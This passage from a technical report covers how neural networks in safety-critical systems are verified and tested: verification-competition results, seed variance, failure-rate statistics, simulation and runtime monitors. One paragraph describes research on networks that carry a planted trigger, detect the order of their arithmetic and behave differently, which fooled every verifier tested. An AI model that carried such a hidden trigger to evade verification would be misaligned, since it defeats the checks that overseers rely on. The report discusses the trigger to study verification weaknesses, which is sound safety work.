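An earlier Safety Net, by Damour and colleagues (2021), did cover the space between grid points. They divided a small part of the ACAS Xu range, with fixed speeds, into 304,000 boxes. For each box, they tried to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table everywhere inside, first with bound propagation and then with exact solvers. Boxes without a proof went into the lookup table. The networks agreed with the table in more than 95 per cent of cases, but they took up between 122 and 218 MB. Extending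 the newer method to continuous regions remains future work.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is a yearly contest in which the organisers run verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. In July 2026 the main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound. Vibecheck came second, deciding 3,108 problems. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five sets of problems.

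| Problem set | Weights and other parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

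A network's size alone is a poor guide to whether a proof is feasible. VGG16 is the largest network in the competition, but its 18 problems are a small sample, and some allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because they multiply varying quantities together, and straight lines enclose the resulting products poorly. Their problem set also leaves out easy cases.

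No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. The networks use weights of mostly +1 or −1 to save memory, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 36 of the 45 cases, so the lack of proofs is due more to the fragility of the networks than to the weakness of the tools.

Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, but this greatly reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained this way. On CIFAR-10, one classifies 83.54 per cent of unaltered images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.04 per cent at a budget of 2/255. Another, trained for 8/255, reaches only 57.19 and 35.49 per cent on the same two measures. Both figures are far below those of the leading network on RobustBench at that budget, although that network's robust accuracy is only an attack-based estimate. Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN reached no answer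 in 2,994 of 60,000 attempts on the six networks.

Proving that no input in a region causes failure is not yet feasible for large language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes solvers and abstract interpretation as usable only on small networks so far, though it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, but the bounds apply to the attention calculation in single layers, not to the text the model produces.

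### Variation between training seeds

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on handwritten digits with different seeds and the same settings. They stopped training each network when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, allowing five minutes per image.

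The networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a budget of 0.007, a little under 2/255, proofs covered an average of 54.3 per cent of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart. For networks that sorted photographs of the surface of Mars by whether they showed frost, the standard deviation was 4.9 to 11.8 points, depending on the budget.

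Le and Cao conclude that many published improvements in certified robustness are unconvincing, because all 11 papers they surveyed report gains smaller than 11.8 points and none gives a confidence interval. Their advice to report confidence intervals is sound, but the comparison is too harsh. They used ordinary training, whereas methods for certified robustness train networks to make proofs succeed, and results from those methods may vary less between seeds. They also chose budgets at which some proofs succeed and others fail, where differences between networks are most visible.

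The proofs remain valid, since each concerns a particular set of weights. A developer may therefore train ten networks and keep the one with the most proofs. Le and Cao object that a random seed that yields many proofs on one set of images may not do so on another. When they split the 100 images in half, networks with more proofs on one half also tended to have more on the other for the digits (a correlation of at least 0.966), but much less reliably for the Mars images (a correlation as low as 0.311). The developer should therefore run the verifier on new images after choosing the network, and again after any retraining.

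### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version of a new tool, did so 955 times, partly because a late bug damaged its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times, and α,β-CROWN did so once.

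The organisers can refute a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT received full marks because nobody had a counterexample. But the team that proposed these problems had removed most images for which a search found a counterexample, and it warns that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. Up to 77 of the proofs therefore come from ACT alone, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported results on other problems. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to write out its proof so that another program can check it.

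A correct proof may not hold for the network running on the car's computer. Most proofs concern exact arithmetic, but computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the usual 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network has millions of such additions, and a graphics processor may do them in a different order from the computer that ran the verifier.

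Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this by building networks that detect the order and precision of the calculations and behave differently when these change. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a trigger, but someone with access to the weights could plant one. For ordinary networks, the danger is greatest where the proof leaves almost no margin between two answers.

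VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 for the same reason. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Now a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers recalculate the output with a fixed version of one program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to the boundary may still depend on the details of the calculation.

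### Regions that describe real conditions

Proofs about images are usually local, so certifying 1,000 test photographs covers only 1,000 small neighbourhoods, and the next frame from the car's camera will almost certainly lie outside all of them. When a pedestrian takes one step, some pixels go from the colour of a coat to the colour of the road, a change of far more than 8/255. A proof can also hold around a photograph that the network gets wrong, such as one of a child that it reports as a clear road.

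Engineers cannot write "a pedestrian in fog" as a region, because they have no specification of a pedestrian in pixel values. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) similarly argues that, for language models, a proof about all inputs of some kind is tractable only if a formal rule can describe those inputs.

Engineers can write a formula for adding artificial fog to one photograph. A common model changes the brightness $I$ of a point at distance $d$ to

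$$I' = I\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,\big(1 - e^{-\beta d}\big),$$

where $A$ is the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ its density. If a dark coat with a brightness of 0.2 is 30 metres away and the fog has a brightness of 0.8, then thickening the fog until visibility falls to 200 metres raises the coat's brightness to about 0.47. That is more than eight times the change that a budget of 8/255 allows. A region that let every pixel vary this much independently would include countless images that no fog could produce, and the proof would probably fail on one of them.

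A better approach is to put the fog formula in front of the network as an extra layer and let only $\beta$ vary, so that the verifier has one input instead of thousands. VNN-COMP has a problem set of this type, in which a second network has learned to slant handwritten digits and the region describes that network's settings. Six tools decided all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. Such a proof covers only the images that the formula or the second network can produce, so it may not cover real fog that hides the legs and leaves the head visible.

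The regions in current benchmarks are often tiny as well. The moving-camera problems in the table above allow movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of around 0.00025 degrees, much less than a camera shakes on a moving car. For real fog and vibration, testers still have to record a sample of scenes and use it to estimate how often the detector fails.

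## How much testing a failure rate requires

The lower the failure rate testers want to claim, the more scenes they need. A few hundred recorded scenes are enough to show that a detector misses about one pedestrian in ten. Showing that a system meets the rates safety engineers set for the most dangerous failures would take thousands of years of testing on a single unit.

### Failure-rate targets

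The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure condition to the order of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, or one in a billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from a target for the whole aircraft of fewer than one accident caused by system failures in 10 million hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, and divides the target equally among them.

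A target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour is less extravagant than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That figure is for one critical system, and an aircraft has many.

Other industries have similar scales. The table combines the FAA's limits with approximate figures compiled in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) for cars and for IEC 61508, the general industrial standard.

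| Failures per hour, at most about | General industry | Cars | Aviation failure condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-9}$ | | | Catastrophic |
| $10^{-8}$ | SIL 4 | ASIL D | |
| $10^{-7}$ | SIL 3 | ASIL B and C | Hazardous |
| $10^{-6}$ | SIL 2 | ASIL A | |
| $10^{-5}$ | SIL 1 | | Major |
| $10^{-3}$ | | | Minor |

For functions that run only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, IEC 61508 limits failures to about one in 10,000 uses at SIL 4 and one in ten at SIL 1.

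These targets apply to complete functions, so engineers must convert them before comparing them with a network's accuracy. Lohn does this for a network that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If every wrong answer counted as a failure, even $10^{-3}$ failures per hour would require an accuracy of 99.999997 per cent. That requirement is too strict for most designs, because a car can often tolerate one bad image if the next is right. But the calculation shows how far an accuracy of 99 per cent is from even the loosest target in the table.

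### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a component fails each test with probability $p$, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, testers need enough tests that a component exactly as bad as $p$ would pass them all by luck no more than one time in 20:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

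The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. A claim of less than one failure in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

The same rule holds for hours of operation. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one unit. Testing 1,000 units in parallel would still take 342 years. Testing a single unit to SIL 4 would take 34,000 years.

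A confidence level of 99 per cent raises the requirement from $3/p$ to $4.6/p$ tests. Testers can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, which takes about $4.7/p$ tests at 95 per cent confidence, or 47,000 for a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000.

### Attempts to avoid the long test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines whether any statistical method could avoid such long tests. It considers a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than $10^{-9}$ per hour. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

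Testing can still take impractically long with reliability growth models, in which engineers record how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, then extend the trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the study, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

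Debugging slows down because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

Redundancy is another possible shortcut. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability of a system failure is about

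$$3 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

per run. Testers could measure each version's failure rate in a reasonable time and calculate the rest.

However, programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Tests can't rule out joint failures at very low rates either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

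The same objection applies to the pair of airport-sign networks that Dmitriev and colleagues proposed for level C, because a test that finds no shared errors can't show that the two networks very rarely fail together.

Enough testing is feasible for some systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would need only 1.32 years to reach their target. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

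Computers have also become much faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing. But other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the test oracle are completely trustworthy.

### Accepting the development process

Regulators therefore accept conventional software at the highest levels based largely on how its developers built and checked it. The FAA explains that engineers traditionally found design errors through exhaustive testing and direct inspection, which may still suit simple systems. For complex systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can determine all the system's possible states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers may instead use development assurance, which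 for software means a process such as DO-178C. Even at level A, developers don't have to measure a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

General industry gives statistics a larger formal role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for safety validation at SIL 4. But another part of the standard says that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

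Good development practice does not measure a system's failure rate, and experts disagree about what it proves. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini complain that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreed view of how dependable a system built with the practices for a given SIL should be expected to be. Some practitioners reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think such probabilities are impossible to establish and encourage self-deception. Others defend the existing process on the grounds that a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ cannot be measured. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a dispute over which practices make accidents rarer is itself a dispute about probabilities. They want decision-makers to know when the evidence supports only limited confidence.

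A learned component needs as many tests as a conventional program to demonstrate the same failure rate, but it lacks much of the usual process evidence, because nobody can trace its weights to requirements or use structural coverage to show what the tests have missed. The process used to develop learned components also has a much shorter record of success in critical systems.

### Driving miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. Their benchmark was the US road death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car's rate is no higher, developers would need

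$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

Self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers will still have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure an improvement.

| Distance needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
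|---|---|---|---|
| Show the human rate or better, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the cars really are 20 per cent better and gives the test an 80 per cent chance of showing it. If they were only 5 per cent better, the distance needed for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles. These figures also assume a fixed rate for human drivers, although their rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

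Fleets are now much larger than 100 cars. One of Waymo's 2026 recalls covered 3,871 vehicles. If a fleet of that size drove non-stop, as Kalra and Paddock generously assume, it would cover 275 million miles in about four months and 11 billion miles in about 13 years. A company can gather useful evidence about deaths after it puts a large fleet into service, but a regulator who has to decide beforehand won't have that evidence. Injuries and crashes are frequent enough to study sooner, but a low rate of minor crashes does not prove a low rate of fatal ones, because the two may have different causes.

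### What the rule assumes

The zero-failure rule requires independent tests. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but 50 minutes of one drive is nowhere near 30,000 independent tests. If a detector finds a pedestrian in one image, it will probably find the same person a tenth of a second later. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent tests a set of related images is worth:

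$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of images per scene and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a scene. With 300 scenes of 100 images each and a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 images are worth about 594 independent ones. Adding artificial fog to the same scenes would produce more images but no new pedestrians.

The tests must also follow the operational profile, which describes how often each condition and kind of input occurs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers can't use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. This matters for conventional software too, but the profile is harder to describe for a network that receives images, because it includes clothing, road surfaces, reflections and many other details that may affect the network's output.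 The profile can also change after the tests, for example when a new type of electric scooter becomes popular. Attackers don't follow the profile, because they choose inputs that cause failures.

The rule also assumes that the system does not change. If testers find a failure and engineers correct it, the earlier tests no longer count in full, because the correction may have introduced a new fault. Retraining can change a network's output for any image, so the safest course after retraining is to restart the count. Frequent software updates make this difficult for a robotaxi company that needs billions of miles.

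Finally, the test oracle must be right. If people mislabel one image in 1,000, a set of 30,000 has about 30 wrong labels, far too many to support a claim of one failure in 10,000. The worst label errors are those the network shares, because the test records them as passes. This happens, for example, when both the labeller and the network miss a pedestrian in dark clothes.

### Testing by condition and weighting by exposure

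Testers don't have to collect images in the same proportions as real driving. They can test each condition separately and weight each score by how often that condition occurs. The invented pedestrian detector finds 98 per cent of pedestrians in daylight, 90 per cent in fog and 70 per cent in night rain. Daylight accounts for 95 per cent of its encounters, fog for 4 per cent and night rain for 1 per cent. If testers can run 10,000 independent encounters, a random sample would contain only about 100 in night rain. The table compares this sample with a plan that deliberately includes more encounters in difficult conditions.

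| | Random sample | Sample by condition |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in daylight, fog and night rain | 9,500, 400 and 100 | 6,000, 2,000 and 2,000 |
| Margin of error for fog | ±2.9 points | ±1.3 points |
| Margin of error for night rain | ±9.0 points | ±2.0 points |
| Margin of error for the weighted average | ±0.31 points | ±0.34 points |

The margins are for 95 per cent confidence. The second plan makes the night-rain score more than four times as precise and barely affects the average. Engineers can reuse its scores for another city by changing the weights, as long as fog and night rain there resemble the conditions they tested. In simulation, they can also concentrate on rare failures within a condition.

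The weighted average is accurate only if the exposure figures are. If night rain actually accounts for 3 per cent of encounters and daylight for 93, the detector will miss 316 pedestrians in 10,000 instead of the expected 260. Testing on more images would not correct this error, because it comes from the weights rather than the scores.

The lower the failure rate that engineers want to claim, the more damage wrong weights can do. Suppose a much better detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in ordinary conditions but one in ten when low sun reflects off a wet road. Engineers believe that such glare occurs in one encounter in 100,000, so they calculate

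$$10^{-5} + 0.1 \times 10^{-5} = 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

If such glare actually occurs in one encounter in 1,000, the miss rate is about $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, or ten times as high. To show that its share is below one in 100,000 under the zero-failure rule, engineers would have to observe about 300,000 independent encounters on real roads without any such glare. A condition that nobody has listed has a weight of zero in the calculation, however often it occurs.

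### Adding evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a component before they test it. Bayesian methods let them combine this earlier evidence, such as a careful design or a good record with similar products, with the test results. But Littlewood and Strigini show that testing adds little when the required reliability is extremely high. An observer with no prior knowledge who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000. If the observer needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000, she must already practically believe that the system meets the requirement before the test begins.

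Such beliefs are easy to overstate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain important in safety arguments and want a formal treatment of its uncertainty. One way to do this is conservative Bayesian inference, in which engineers state only the part of their belief that they can defend and assume the worst about the rest.

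Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a component fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and they want to be 95 per cent sure that it fails less than once in 10,000. Call the first failure probability $\varepsilon$, the second $b$, and the prior confidence $\theta$. In the worst case that fits this belief, a good component has a failure probability of exactly $\varepsilon$ and a bad one is only just above $b$, where tests have the most trouble telling the two apart. After $n$ tests without a failure, the confidence that the component is good is at least

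$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

This reaches 95 per cent after about 8,300 tests, compared with 30,000 under the zero-failure rule. If the engineers were only 50 per cent sure at the start, they would need about 32,700 tests, so a weak prior belief does not reduce the number of tests needed.

Prior confidence reduces the testing required, but not enough to make it practical for the strictest failure rates. Engineers who are already 90 per cent sure that the rate is $10^{-10}$ failures per hour or lower, and want to be 95 per cent sure that it is $10^{-9}$ or lower, would still need 830 million failure-free hours, or about 95,000 years on one unit.

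They would also have to justify the 90 per cent, perhaps from the development method's record. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past projects, and nobody had any other reason to trust or distrust it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes out of ten give 92 per cent. But a success means the finished product met its ultra-high reliability target, which takes a very long time to establish. Learned components have no comparable record at aviation's levels A and B, where EASA does not yet accept them.

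### Combining robustness with the operational profile

Robustness tests and proofs can also contribute to an estimate of the failure rate. In one kind of model, engineers divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each. The first, $w_i$, is the share of real inputs that fall into cell $i$. The second, $u_i$, is the share of inputs in that cell on which the network fails. The overall failure probability is

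$$p = \sum_i w_i\,u_i.$$

If a proof shows that the network is correct for every input in a cell, $u_i$ is zero. If proofs cover cells that account for 99 per cent of real use, and the network fails on at most one in 1,000 inputs in the remaining cells, the overall failure probability is at most one in 100,000.

This is promising for networks with only a few inputs. Damour and colleagues divided part of the ACAS Xu range into boxes that could serve as cells, but someone would still have to estimate how often real encounters fall into each.

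Camera images fall into far too many cells to list, and nobody knows how often a particular neighbourhood of pixel values occurs. Engineers can group images by a few features, such as distance and visibility, but a proof around one photograph then covers only a tiny part of its group. An adversarial example is not enough to determine $u_i$ either, because it shows that at least one input in the cell causes a failure but not how many do.

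### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network may do on new data than on its training data. The simplest version considers every network that the training process could have produced. If there are $M$ of them, then with probability $1-\delta$ each one satisfies

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{error on training data} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

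where $n$ is the number of independent training examples. The more networks there are to choose from, the easier it is to find one that fits the training data by luck, so the bound gets looser.

A small network with 1,000 weights of 8 bits each has $2^{8000}$ possible versions. With 10 million examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is about 0.017, so the error rate on new data is at most 1.7 percentage points higher than in training. For a network with a million 32-bit weights and a million examples, the term is about 3.3. The bound is then useless, because it limits the error rate only to roughly 330 per cent, and an error rate can never exceed 100 per cent.

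Researchers have developed much tighter bounds, but network size remains a problem. In *MLEAP*, a report for EASA's project of the same name, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tried several bounds on aviation tasks. They obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks but inconclusive results for deep ones. They also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that looks better by such a measure may do worse on new data.

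Even a bound of one or two percentage points is far too loose to show a failure rate of one in 10,000. A separate test set usually gives a tighter limit, because the zero-failure rule holds for a network of any size if its developers did not use the test images to train it or to choose between networks. Both methods assume that the new data come from the same source as the old, so neither covers a change in the operational profile.

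### Systems that vary between runs

Many systems built on large language models choose each word partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same input. An agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps, may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at it on the next.

A single run per task is not enough to show how consistent an agent is. A stricter measure is the probability of success in every one of $k$ attempts, often written pass^k. If an agent succeeds with probability $q$ on a task and the attempts are independent, this probability is $q^k$. An agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has a 43 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. With a 99 per cent success rate, the chance is 92 per cent.

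Two systems with the same average success rate can differ in how often they succeed on every attempt. Suppose two assistants check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and both have an average detection rate of 90 per cent. The first detects each combination 90 per cent of the time, while the second always detects nine combinations out of ten and always misses the tenth. If each combination is tested eight times, the first assistant detects 43 per cent of them every time, and the second 90 per cent. The second may be easier to make safe, since a pharmacist can check for a known weakness. Running the first assistant several times could catch many of its errors, but this would not help the second.

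To estimate the measure, testers run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

They then average this over the tasks. For nine successes in ten runs and $k = 8$, the result is 9/45, or 20 per cent, while ten successes would give 100 per cent. One run can thus change a single task's estimate by 80 percentage points, so testers need many runs, many tasks or both.

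Repeating the same tasks does not replace testing on new ones. If an agent completes 300 tasks 100 times each without a failure, the 30,000 successes are good evidence about those 300 tasks. For a claim about new tasks from the same source, however, they count as only 300 independent tests. Under the zero-failure rule, that is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 100, but not a lower rate.

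## Testing the whole system, with its monitors and fallbacks

How often a car will hit someone depends on how its detector's misses are spread over time, as well as on the share of images in which it misses a pedestrian. If a camera takes ten images a second, a car at 50 km/h moves about 1.4 metres between images. If the detector misses a pedestrian in one image and finds her in the next, the car brakes a tenth of a second late, which is usually harmless. But if it misses her in ten images in a row, the car travels 14 metres before it reacts. A detector that misses pedestrians for one full second in every ten is therefore far more dangerous than one that misses them in every tenth image, although both miss them in 10 per cent of images.

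Long runs of misses are a real danger because successive images are not independent tests. Glare or a dark coat that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide her in the next.

The rest of the software also affects safety. A program that keeps tracking a pedestrian for half a second after the detector loses her can compensate for missed detections in about five images. The software can also respond badly to a correct detection, as when the Waymo car detected a flooded road and drove on.

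### Closed-loop scenarios

Testers therefore run the complete software in simulated scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. They set the van's position, the pedestrian's speed, the weather and so on, and then the simulation repeats four steps:

1. The simulator draws the camera image for the current positions of everything in the scene.
2. The network and the rest of the car's software process the image and choose how to steer and brake.
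3. The simulator moves the car accordingly, and the pedestrian and other drivers react.
4. A tenth of a second later in simulated time, the cycle starts again, until the car has passed safely or hit something.

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change its next input. Recorded images cannot be used for this because the next image is the same whether or not the car brakes. Testers score the outcome, such as whether the car hit a pedestrian and how close it came. They can repeat each scenario at every severity of fog or rain, as they do when testing a single component.

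Serious failures are rare in simulation too. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that it takes 10 million random runs to estimate a failure probability of one in 1,000 to within a relative error of 1 per cent.

### Importance sampling

Testers can reduce the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure probability from $n$ runs is

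$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ ends in failure}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out less than a second ahead of the car in one encounter in 10,000, and testers make this happen in half of their 10,000 runs. Each of those runs counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a run. If 400 of them end in a collision and no other run does, the estimated collision rate is 400 × 0.0002/10,000, or eight per million encounters. With ordinary random sampling, 10,000 runs would include about one such pedestrian and probably no collision.

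The method needs a good choice of $q$. If the simulation never produces a scenario that causes failures on real roads, the estimate leaves those failures out. If it produces one far too rarely, a single failure can get a huge weight and distort the result. To choose $q$, testers often use the cross-entropy method, which runs a batch of scenarios, picks the most dangerous ones and shifts $q$ towards them. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applies it to crashes in which another vehicle changes lanes.

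*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) used importance sampling, guided by the cross-entropy method, to test a driving system that failed in about one in 100,000 runs. This gave a more precise estimate of the failure probability than the same number of ordinary runs. The researchers checked the estimate against 1.3 million ordinary runs, which would contain only about 13 failures at that rate.

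### Adaptive stress testing

To fix a system, engineers need examples of how it fails as well as a failure rate. Almost any system can fail if its surroundings are hostile enough, but some of these failures teach engineers little, such as a crash that nobody could have avoided because an oncoming car swerved at the last moment. To avoid such cases, *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail a method that looks for the most likely way to reach a failure.

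At each time step $t$, the search program chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next movement. With $s_t$ for the state of the simulation, it tries to solve

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure}.$$

The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. Three disturbances with a probability of one in ten each are therefore preferable to a single disturbance with a probability of one in 100,000. The program uses reinforcement learning, trying many sequences and gradually concentrating on the promising ones. One version needs only to control the simulator's random numbers, so testers can use it on software whose inner workings they do not know.

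Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X while the FAA was developing it. They found likely sequences of events that led to near mid-air collisions in encounters involving two or three aircraft, and reported them to the developers. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but the older TCAS did not. Developers could use the same comparison to search for cases in which a retrained network fails but the previous version did not.

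*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. A neural network trained with deep reinforcement learning chose the disturbances, and it found likelier failures than the earlier tree search with less computation. Neither version can prove that a system has no failures, and finding the most likely failure does not give the system's overall failure rate.

### From simulation to real roads

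A simulated failure rate applies to real roads only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes the failures. There are good reasons to doubt that simulators do this. An error in the simulator setup was one of the two main causes of failed tests in the airport-sign project. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* leaves more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians to future work. Schnitzer and colleagues list problems with synthetic data among their safety concerns, because a network trained on such data may behave differently in operation. None of these sources is a measurement of the gap between simulation and real roads.

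Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality for a particular system by running the same scenarios on a track and in the simulator. They should compare intermediate results as well as collisions. Suppose the car stops in time in every run, but the detector first finds the dummy pedestrian at 42 metres on the track and at 55 metres in the simulator. The car then has 13 metres more to react in the simulator, almost a second at 50 km/h, so it might pass a harder scenario in simulation but collide in the same scenario on the road.

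This comparison covers only what testers can safely stage. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a report on testing military systems, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) point out that some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly. They suggest treating such systems like junior doctors. The operator first allows only the least risky function, under supervision, while the system records what it would have done with the riskier ones. Engineers then use the records to decide what to allow next. But the records are open-loop, so nobody sees how the surroundings would have reacted to an action the system did not take.

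### Kinds of runtime monitor

Some failures will remain after these tests, so engineers add runtime monitors to catch them in operation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor.

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is operating within its permitted conditions. It can use ordinary rules, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from the runway, and sensors other than the camera. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

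An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data. It might compare the brightness and contrast of an image with the range in the training set. Engineers can also track gradual changes in the data as a whole over weeks or months. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) advises updating the operational design domain (ODD) and the safety evidence when such changes occur.

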